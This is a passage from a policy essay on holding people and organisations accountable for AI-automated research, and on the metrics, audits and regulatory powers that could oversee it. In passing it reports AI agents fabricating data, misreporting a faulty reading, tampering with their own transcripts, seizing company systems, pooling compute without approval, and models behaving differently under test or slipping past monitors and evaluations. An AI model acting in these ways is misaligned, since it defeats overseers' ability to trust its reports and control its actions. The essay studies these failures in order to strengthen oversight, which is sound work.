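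The volume of data and claims is also a problem. King observes that modern instruments already produce more data than people alone could analyse. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that automated methods often generate scientific claims faster than anyone can independently examine them, although they do not measure how much faster. Their system requires human approval at important stages and sends a project back if the evidence is insufficient. They also plan a randomised trial with 50 students to test whether AI feedback helps people find major problems in research without misleading them.

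A director who cannot read every record can check a random sample. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 records without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 sampled records are clean, the director can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean records support a limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence. In a study with a million records, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 errors. Random sampling is also likely to miss a rare result that would change the conclusion.

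Two other requirements could restrain a laboratory whose agents do more work than its people can keep up with. The laboratory must have enough staff to conduct each study properly, and an inspector could argue that one director with 10,000 agents does not meet this requirement. Its quality assurance unit must also be entirely separate from the people who run the study. But that rule was written for groups of people, and it is unclear whether one copy of a model could audit a study that another copy ran.

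Research misconduct rules have a different weakness, because they depend on someone's state of mind. In research that the US Public Health Service funds, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a person commits intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If an AI agent invents data, there may be no such person, and the rules exclude honest error. Revised regulations, which institutions have had to follow since January 2026, define recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A scientist who knows that agents sometimes make up data and publishes their results unchecked could meet that definition, but one who made sensible checks and missed the invention probably would not. A journal might then have to retract a fabricated result even though nobody had committed misconduct.

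### Clearing the people in a laboratory of robots

American rules on individuals are especially strict in laboratories that hold "select agents", the government's term for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The laboratory must register and appoint a responsible official with the authority to act on its behalf. The official must make sure that the laboratory follows the rules and inspects its rooms every year. The official must also be physically present at the site, and the regulations expressly rule out doing the job by telephone or video.

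Everyone with access to the pathogens needs personal approval from the government, which follows a check of criminal and other records and lasts for up to three years. Under the regulations, a person has access if they can carry, use or manipulate a pathogen, or get hold of one.

The responsible official does not approve findings, so no amount of data would overwhelm them. The weakness is that the government can clear only human beings. Suppose AI agents run a robotic laboratory that grows a listed bacterium. A technician who can open the freezer needs clearance, and an employee who uses the robots to manipulate the bacterium from another building probably does too. The AI agent that does most of the manipulating needs none, because it is not an individual and has no record to check. An engineer at the model's supplier whose update changes how the agent behaves may not need clearance either.

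Some experiments also require government approval in advance, such as deliberately giving a listed pathogen a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally and that could make disease harder to control. A scientist planning such an experiment should know to apply. Agents might select it from thousands of possibilities and run it overnight, and the laboratory would have broken the rule before the official heard about it. The laboratory might also argue that nobody had acted deliberately. King warns about connecting scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Equipment that cannot start a restricted experiment without proof of approval would be a better safeguard here than an official on site.

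### Certifying a batch without reading the data

In the EU, a batch of medicine cannot go on sale until a qualified person has certified in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the product's marketing authorisation require. Directive 2001/83/EC requires this person to have a degree-level education in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, and normally at least two years of practical experience. National authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects their duties.

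Under an annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines, the qualified person must carry out the certification personally. They are also responsible for 21 further points, including whether the company has finished investigating anything that went wrong, but trained staff or outside firms can carry out those tasks. The qualified person may rely on the company's quality system, provided that they have continuing grounds to trust it.

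Of the four roles, this one is best suited to handling large amounts of data. A factory may record more readings for one batch than anybody could study, and the qualified person has never had to study them all. AI could carry out many of the checks and report only the exceptions. The signature would then mean that someone with the right training had good reason to trust the system. Judging whether the system can be trusted may require more knowledge of statistics than of pharmacy.

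The European Commission published a draft annex on AI for consultation in July 2025. For manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. A company could use a fixed image-recognition model to look for cracked vials, but it could not use, for any of these tasks, a language-model agent of the kind that searched for the catalyst.

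### Inventions that nobody conceived

US and UK courts have already refused patents where the law required a human inventor and the applicant named none. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor and saying that no person had invented either of them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court rejected the applications because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court also required a human inventor in December 2023, and it rejected Thaler's further argument that owning the machine entitled him to the patents.

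Neither court had to decide when a person who uses AI as a tool counts as the inventor. The British judges remarked that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to have used DABUS as a tool. In 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office advised that a human must have contributed significantly to the invention, borrowing the test for joint inventors. It withdrew that advice in November 2025. Under its revised guidance, AI systems are instruments, like laboratory equipment, and the only test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

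The research manager in the catalyst case probably did not do this. The manager supplied a target cost and the reactor's specifications, and American courts have long held that wanting a result is not the same as conceiving the means to achieve it. A chemist who spotted a promising pattern in the agents' results and used it to work out the final compound would have a better claim.

If no person conceived the catalyst, the company cannot patent it in the United States. It can keep the formula secret or publish it, which should stop others from patenting it. Secrecy may be bad for safety, because a patent application describes the compound and how to make it, which lets other chemists study its dangers. The company may also be tempted to name an employee who did very little as the inventor. The patent office normally presumes that the named inventors are correct. But a competitor accused of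 copying could demand the agents' logs in court and use them to attack the patent, and a knowingly false declaration can be a crime.

Mukherjee and Chang would avoid this problem by recognising the person who orchestrated the work and put the invention into practice, even when AI supplied the pivotal insight. Germany's highest civil court moved partly in this direction in 2024 by accepting an application that named Thaler as the inventor and mentioned that he had prompted DABUS. A broader rule would encourage companies to publish what their agents find, but it would also bring the meaning of "inventor" close to "project manager".

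Patent law can require a human inventor without doing much harm. If there isn't one, the state refuses the patent, and other people may use the idea if they learn of it. But if no engineer understands a bridge's design, refusing to seal it means going without the bridge, and lowering the standard for the seal puts the people who cross the bridge at risk.

### A senior officer who answers for the system

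The law could hold a senior manager responsible for the system that produced a design, instead of asking whether anyone understood the design itself. The UK has done something similar in banking since 2016. Under the senior managers regime, a bank must tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally if they prove that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably have taken.

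A regulator has held a manager responsible for his oversight of a technical project that an outside supplier ran. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023, the regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed the outsourcing properly. The regulator did not need to show that he had written or understood the faulty software. A research director who accepts a supplier's assurances about its AI agents could be in a similar position.

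American food and drug law can be harsher. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict executives of a minor crime even if they did not know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rodents in one of the company's warehouses. His position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem, and he had not done so. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

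The main objection is that a senior officer may understand the agents no better than the plant manager did. Regulators know roughly what a careful computer migration looks like, but "reasonable steps" is a much less useful standard when nobody knows how to check a system's work. The stricter American rule doesn't depend on whether the officer took reasonable steps, but it risks making the officer, instead of the plant manager, a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't control. Its powerlessness defence would reduce that unfairness, but would protect executives most when their agents were hardest to control.

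Even so, a senior officer has options that the plant manager lacked, such as slowing the agents down, hiring more reviewers or refusing to use a system that nobody can test. The officer may deserve blame for not using them, even if he or she could not have known about test 311. A legislature could make this fairer by requiring officers to show what they did to test and limit the agents, rather than expecting them to understand every result.

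### A licence for the organisation

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the human driver's responsibility with a company's. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company must agree to answer for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, must be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of carrying out its duties. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over after a proper warning. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

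If a self-driving car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act lets the regulator order the company to make changes, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Companies face criminal penalties if they withhold safety information or give false information. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes the manufacturer or developer as directly liable for offences, but the Act mostly relies on the regulator's gentler measures.

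Interface proposes extending the principle to AI agents through five levels of autonomy. Users would carry most of the liability at the two lowest levels, while developers would carry more at the highest, where users have little control. In engineering, a similar law could license the firm that runs the design agents and drop the requirement that an engineer understand each design. Many American states already license engineering firms, but they also require licensed engineers.

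Such a law would be harder to write for research than for driving. The Act can base its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers, and a car performs much the same task millions of times. Research has no comparable standard, and each project is different. Handing control back to a person is also slower. A driver who gets enough warning can look up and see the road, but an engineer called in after the agents have worked for eleven weeks might need weeks to catch up.

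The most serious objection to licensing only the organisation is that its employees lose a personal reason to resist it. Individually licensed engineers who seal a dangerous plan can lose their licences and their careers, so they have grounds to refuse even when the company is in a hurry. The regulator could threaten to withdraw the company's licence, but may hesitate if a whole industry depends on the company's agents.

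### Certifying the tool

Regulators could also examine the AI system itself. The aviation industry already does this for software tools. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, a developer must qualify a tool (prove that it is reliable) if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software than for one that could only fail to detect an error.

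The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has urged the US government to adopt third-party verification for AI, with a professional engineer in responsible charge. In a separate position statement, it argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. An engineer would then seal the software that designs bridges instead of the bridge itself, and would have to vouch for a trained model, which is much harder to understand than a bridge.

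In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA took a narrower approach. A company that uses AI to support a decision about a drug would first define the exact question the model helps answer. It would then need stronger evidence if the model had more influence on the decision or if a mistake would do more harm. The FDA would not have to declare a model safe in general, but an agent that does many tasks would need many separate assessments.

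A certificate also goes out of date when the tool changes. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 30,000 test designs without a dangerous error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one design in 10,000. If an expert took three hours to judge each design, the testing would take 90,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work. In principle, the developer would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model. Freezing the model, as the EU's draft annex would require, avoids the retesting but leaves users with older AI.

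Automated tests could greatly cut the cost where there is a clear right answer, as with the strength of a beam, although the testing software would also need checking. They would help less with questions such as whether a new material will corrode after thirty years. An engineer who understands the particular bridge would also have to decide whether it was close enough to the test designs for the certificate to apply.

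## What would regulators need to see inside an automated research process?

A regulator that cannot follow thousands of decisions by AI agents can instead measure the process that produces them. It would need to know how often mistakes get past every check, how quickly people stop an agent that misbehaves, and which decisions and resources the agents control. It would also need an outsider with access to the raw records, because a company can make any of these figures look better than it should. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended requiring more disclosure.

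### How much oversight is missing?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed more than a dozen metrics for automated AI research. One of their main concerns is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They treat oversight capacity (the expertise, staff and tools available) separately, because a company may not use all of it.

In an invented example, agents make 400 important changes to a company's software each week, and a proper review of each takes two hours, so the company needs 800 hours of review a week. Its reviewers have 500 hours, but their managers move 200 of those to a product launch, which leaves 300 hours for review and a shortfall of 500. If the agents double their output, the shortfall grows to 1,300 hours. A tool that halved the time per review would then bring it back to 500.

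Real oversight is harder to count, so each metric covers only part of it.

| Who would act | Purpose | What they would track |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | See whether automation helps safety research as much as other research | AI's scores on research tasks, staff surveys, controlled trials comparing AI with people |
| Companies | See how automation affects oversight | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, researchers' use of time, agents' permissions, incidents in which AI subverted the work, studies of what reviewers missed |
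| Companies | See how far automation has gone | Number of researchers, uses of computing power, capital share of research spending |
| Governments | Collect confidential reports, perhaps as industry-wide totals | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, uses of computing power, capital share |
| Outside researchers | Make estimates and build tools | Headcount and computing power from public sources; time-tracking software and surveys |

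The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things such as computing power rather than people. It should rise as agents replace researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry if a company used AI in more high-stakes decisions while defects in the AI's work were increasing.

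In a September paper, Chan and 21 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that policymakers consider requiring standard reports to officials and auditors. The reports would cover how likely AI progress is to accelerate dramatically, whether that acceleration has begun, and how well people still oversee the research.

The first of these depends heavily on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress slows over time if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and speeds up if *r* is above 1. Existing estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 but are very uncertain. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A better estimate could help a government judge how much time it has to prepare, but it requires data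 on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

Reports on oversight would be more useful for deciding who is responsible. They would explain how a company decides to use its AI research systems more widely and where those systems take part in high-stakes decisions. An investigator could use them to find where these decisions are made, and who is present, before anything went wrong.

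### Planting mistakes to see who finds them

Pistillo and colleagues propose measures that focus on checking and decision-making, since agents already do most of the hands-on work. One measure is the share of planted flaws that every layer of review misses. For example, a company might hide a backdoor (a secret way past security) in an agent's code and see whether its monitors or staff find it.

American regulators already require similar tests elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside patients' samples, without knowing the correct results. In the catalyst case, the chemical company could have inserted a false pressure reading into its laboratory data once a month. It would have learnt whether its agents reported such readings or blamed the sensor,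 as they had in test 311.

The result depends on what counts as finding a flaw and where the test flaws are planted. Suppose monitors cover 90% of a company's agent activity and flag 90% of the flaws there, and staff read every flag and recognise 80% of the flagged flaws. People then catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, and miss 35%. If the company counts every flagged flaw as a catch, its reported miss rate falls to 19%. If it also plants flaws only where the monitors are watching, the reported rate falls to 10%, although its controls are the same.

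Pistillo and colleagues rule out the second shortcut by asking for a count of flaws across all agent activity. Their wording may allow the first, because they count flaws that "bypass both AI monitors and human reviewers", and a flaw that a monitor flagged has not bypassed the monitors, even if nobody read the flag. This would matter a great deal at Anthropic, where people read roughly one flag in 2,000. A regulator could prevent this by counting a flaw as caught only once someone has acted on it.

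A company could also plant easy flaws or warn its reviewers. Even a test run honestly probably makes detection look better than it is, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The results would be less inflated if an outsider chose the flaws and the dates. The regulator should also ask for the number of false alarms, because a monitor could catch every planted flaw by flagging everything.

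### How long can an agent keep going?

Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long it takes to deal with a problem by adding three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. In OpenAI's chatbot incident of September 2026, the total was two hours and 48 minutes, but a company that reported only how quickly its staff opened alerts would have reported three minutes.

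The average time to close an alert can hide long delays on serious ones. If staff close 99 harmless alerts in ten minutes each and take ten days to close a serious one, the average is just over two and a half hours and the median is ten minutes. A regulator would learn more from the longest delays and from separate figures for serious alerts. It would also need to know how many alerts agents had closed without human review, a figure Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately.

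Only flaws that the monitors flag have a review time, so a company with poor monitors can appear to have fast staff. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. A review time measured from the July alert that exposed the agents would have left out that week.

A sudden increase in the delay may mean that a flood of alerts has overwhelmed the staff. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat such an increase as an alarm. Quarterly reports would be too slow for this, so a company would have to report the delay continuously or notify the government as soon as it passed a limit.

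### What agents lead, and what they can spend

Regulators could also ask for the automation level of each type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task. A company-wide figure can hide these cases. If a company has ten projects of ten tasks each and reports 26% of its tasks at AL4, agents could be leading two or three tasks in every project, or every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere.

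Companies would presumably grade themselves, and they could blur the boundary between AL3, where people make the choices, and AL4, where people approve the work. For example, a researcher might click through choices that agents had prepared, and the company might call this close direction. OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates by type of task but not their automation levels, so outsiders cannot compare its figures directly with Anthropic's.

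Another proposed measure is how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone, and what access they have to training runs and the tests used to evaluate models. An agent that only makes existing software run faster can do limited damage. If it can also train a new model and choose its tests, it could influence every later model.

An allowance that looks harmless for one agent can be enormous for a group. If each of 30,000 agents may use ten chip-hours a day, together they have 300,000. One of the forty training rounds in the earlier example took roughly 1.1 million chip-hours, so the agents could pool their allowances and run a whole round in under four days without permission. Pistillo and colleagues therefore include groups of agents that can coordinate.

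A manager could make the figure much smaller by approving a huge budget once a month, because every experiment would then count as authorised. Regulators could detect this by asking how much computing power agents used per human approval.

### Proposals that people ought to refuse

Pistillo and colleagues would test whether the people who approve important decisions have real authority over them. They would mix flawed proposals with the genuine ones and record how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject.

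The company would first have to say which decisions it reserves for humans. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a standard list of such decisions, from starting a costly training run to retiring a model. Companies would also describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

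A committee could score 100% by rejecting everything, so the regulator would also need to know how many sound proposals it turned down. The rarest decisions are the hardest to test, because a committee that considers six large training runs a year would probably notice twenty fake proposals. If the regulator submitted only two, a committee that catches half of all bad proposals would have a one in four chance of catching both and scoring 100%. The test would work better for frequent decisions, such as whether to give an agent more permissions.

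### What lawmakers have done so far

California has gone furthest. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of the largest AI developers. After the break-ins of 2026, he changed his mind and ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including outside checks on developers' safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

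In a report dated 16 November, the Government Operations Agency recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency also wants mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that none of these recommendations is binding without new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

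In Congress, Representative George Whitesides introduced a bipartisan bill in August to monitor self-improving AI systems. Two other bills would cover models that a company uses only internally, though mainly through reports on risks and incidents.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety | Law since September 2026 |
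| AB 1405, California | Creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence | Law since September 2026 |
| Government Operations Agency report, California | Recommends disclosure of computing power and compulsory outside testing | Not binding |
| Whitesides bill, US House | Would monitor self-improving AI systems | Introduced in August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Would require confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | Introduced in July 2026 |
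| AI Incident Reporting Act, US Congress | Would require reports about some internal models, including those able to automate AI research | Introduced in June 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commits companies to internal controls and an external auditor | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

IFP opposes legal mandates for most research metrics. It thinks companies should voluntarily publish figures such as AI's share of research tasks, how often humans review the work and how computing power is used. Under its proposal, Congress would require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave, and would strengthen whistleblower protections. This fits IFP's general preference for policies that impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small.

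But IFP itself finds that voluntary disclosure has been limited, and a company has the least reason to volunteer its worst figures. With incident reports, the government would learn about an accident after it happened, but it might not learn that the share of planted flaws reviewers missed had doubled in the months before.

### Who would check the figures?

California's new law SB 813 covers organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and a second new law, AB 1405, covers auditors who assess whether systems comply with state law, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains. The state must publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent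 Oversight*. In his order, Newsom asked whether developers should have to use outside verifiers, which suggests that the new laws do not require it. The November report would make their use compulsory.

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a more agreeable one next time. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report recommends that California license auditors, take licences away from those who lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Assignment would remove the company's choice, but so few organisations may have the expertise that the state might keep assigning the same ones.

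Embedded evaluators would work inside a company instead of visiting it occasionally. They could plant a flaw without warning or watch what happens when a monitor fails. Chan and colleagues' September paper compares them with staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's embedded evaluators would be there because the company had promised to admit them. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's researchers may also become too sympathetic to them.

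The White House Accord also depends on the company's consent. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. A company could hire an auditor, restrict what the auditor saw and still claim to have complied.

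### What voluntary access produced at Anthropic

METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic is the best test so far of what an invited outsider can achieve. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from it that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run, because Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence and a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway.

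METR's summary of the redactions supports the first reason. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces that summary in German. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted even the analysis of possible bottlenecks. But METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

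The summary doesn't mention the dropped check, so Pistillo and colleagues are the only source for that claim. If they are right, dropping the check may be a more serious problem than redaction, because readers can see where text was redacted but may not be able to tell that a question was removed from the assessment.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore still depends on their goodwill. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR disclosed these compromises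 itself, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not need to make them.

Voluntary access can still produce criticism. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. When outsiders with access disagree with a company in this way, other people have little way of judging who is right. Under California's proposal, the public might still see a redacted version of a licensed verifier's findings, but regulators with legal powers would receive them in full.

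### Secrets, costs and measures that go out of date

Publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could help rivals go faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator. Many of the proposed measures would not reveal the causes. For example, a rival would learn very little about how to train a model from the number of planted flaws that reviewers missed. IFP adds that the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry's general technical metrics.

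Industry-wide totals could still reveal a company's secrets. If two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. If three contribute, any two could share their figures and work out the third's. Confidential reports to the government would avoid this, but they would make its files a valuable target for spies, and victims and insurers could not use them.

Some measures take much more work than others. A company already knows how many researchers it employs and how much computing power it buys. Studies of what reviewers missed take far more effort, and planted tests take up scarce staff attention. If staff read 50 transcripts a week and five are fakes, they read 10% fewer real ones. Chan and colleagues' September paper would apply the strongest requirements only to companies whose systems lead in automating AI research or pass some meaningful threshold.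 The chemical company in the catalyst case would probably be exempt from these.

A measure that seems sensible today may soon become useless. AI's share of new code at Anthropic already exceeds 90%, so it has little room left to rise. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might slow the research changed several times during the assessment. These are strong reasons not to put exact formulas into a statute. A legislature could instead require companies to keep the underlying records and let an agency revise the measures every year. If regulators waited for perfect measures, they would have no earlier figures to compare against.

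The verifiers will have to use AI too, because no audit firm can read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Suppose a company's monitor and an auditor's monitor each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If the monitors come from similar models and both miss the same 8% of flaws for the same reason, the auditor's monitor catches at most a fifth of the flaws that the company's monitor missed.

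The records may also be unreliable. In a September paper, Chan and colleagues report that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing AI as security-critical because AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour. Tests of the models can fail too. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations could not distinguish Anthropic's normal models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals.

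Regulators could require companies to store logs where agents cannot change them, and ask auditors to use AI from a different developer. They could also test an auditor's AI by planting flaws in the material they give to auditors. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works, but the test would only cover the kinds of flaw that regulators had thought to plant.

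## What could regulators permit, forbid or stop?

Suppose a regulator learns that a company's reviewers miss a third of the flaws that testers plant in its AI agents' work. To act on this, the regulator needs the power to refuse permission for the research, limit it or stop it. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which leaves state laws and general-purpose statutes (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In June 2026, the Commerce Department relied on export controls to block access to new Anthropic models for a time.

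Proposals for AI-specific regulatory powers differ in whether they would control companies, training runs, computing power or particular decisions. Controls on companies and computing power suit automated research best, because regulators can still find both when AI agents move from one step to the next without pausing. It is much harder to decide what evidence should justify using these controls.

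### Licensing the run, the model or the company

A regulator could require a company to get a licence before it trains a large model, or before it releases one. Either requirement gives the regulator a clear opportunity to refuse, but automated research could produce too many training runs to review in time. In the earlier example of forty training rounds, agents start a new round about every 45 hours, so the training takes about 75 days. If the regulator took two weeks to examine each round, one at a time, the reviews would take 80 weeks. The regulator could approve all forty rounds in advance, but it would be approving choices the agents had not yet made. Licensing only the finished model would avoid the queue, but by then the company might have used each version to help build the next.

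In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to the company rather than to individual models. A company that develops frontier AI on a large enough scale would have to manage the serious risks from all of that work, including those from weak security and from its internal use of unreleased models. These duties would apply whether a round of development produced a new model or changed an old one. Bank supervisors work in a similar way. They examine how a bank decides whom to lend to, rather than approving every loan, and they can restrict the bank if its controls are poor.

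The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties depend on its finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that auditors would check whether a large developer follows its own safety plan, while licensed verifiers would also judge whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a start-up that had spent $5 billion but had only $40 million in revenue would not have the heavier duties.

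Entity-based regulation works badly when no single company does much of the work. If forty companies each did one round of work on a downloaded model, perhaps none would be big enough for the duties to apply. A model licence would still cover the result, because it depends on what the model has become, but the regulator would have to decide which of the forty companies needed to apply.

### Decisions that agents may not make

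A non-delegable decision is one that a law or a company reserves for a human. The usual candidates are what Pistillo and colleagues call authorisation decisions, such as whether to allow large training runs, internal deployment or weaker oversight of agents. A misaligned agent with authority over these decisions could, for example, approve safety experiments that waste resources or use computing power to make itself better at hacking.

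Shutting a system down needs a different rule, because if only a person could stop a run, an automated monitor that detected trouble at night would have to wait for someone to wake up. A law could let any monitor or employee stop the work but require a person to decide whether to restart it. OpenAI made a decision of this kind when it restarted its tests in July 2026, days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

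Senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI still make these decisions, but they do so by habit and company policy. Anthropic is only considering a formal requirement. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their published safety plans, so a company could bind itself by listing in its plan the decisions reserved for people. It could also remove the list later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that made a significant change to its plan would have to publish a justification within 30 days, so it could hand a reserved decision to agents before publishing its reasons.

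### What an approval needs behind it

The plant manager in the catalyst case approved production after reading two pages, which would satisfy a law that required only human approval. To require more than a signature, a law would have to stop companies from dividing a decision into pieces too small to need approval. If the law required human approval only for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, agents could run forty rounds of 2 × 10²⁴ without it. The limit should therefore apply to the total operations used since a person last approved the work. Agents could then run five rounds but would need new approval before the sixth.

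The computers should also require a key that agents do not hold before the work can start. A rule in a staff handbook offers no protection if agents ignore it. Similarly, American nuclear regulations allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. But the lock would have to withstand agents that are good at breaking into computers. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's own research systems.

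Whoever approves a proposal needs information from outside the group of agents that made it. Otherwise the approver may just follow the agents, as most people did in Anthropic's experiment on steering. The company could have a second team, using AI from a different developer, argue against each proposal and list the alternatives the agents left out.

Reserving careful decisions for people limits the speed of the research because those decisions take time. If a committee must approve the work every five rounds and takes a week each time, forty rounds require eight weeks of deliberation on top of the 75 days of training. The committee could save time by deliberating while the previous rounds were still running, but it would then have to decide without their results.

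Treating every decision this way would halt research, so a law could instead match oversight to how independently the agents work and how much harm they could do. An agent that tidies code under an engineer's direction needs only ordinary review, but one that runs a training project from a general request, at AL4, should need approval for each major step. The law could forbid AL5, where no person has to take part, for the reserved decisions but allow it for testing software.

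### Making the case before training continues

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one for offshore installations. The operator has to show that it has identified the major hazards and controlled them, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument.

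A company that automates AI research might have to argue that its agents cannot leave the systems assigned to them, that its monitors would detect an attempt, and that its staff could stop a run in time. It would need evidence for each claim, such as the results of planted tests. It could continue training only while the claims held, so it would have to make a new case if it gave the agents new permissions or if their abilities jumped unexpectedly. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider such conditions for continued development, including robust monitoring of automated research and limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period.

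A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps a regulator that knows less than the company. But people can write a persuasive case for something dangerous. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review criticised the aircraft's safety case and found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

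An AI model's clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. If AI agents also drafted the safety case, the company would be relying on the agents' own argument that they could be trusted.

### Limiting what agents can spend

Regulators could also limit how much computing power agents may use without human approval. The limit would work even if nobody understood the research, because every experiment needs chips and a data centre can measure their use.

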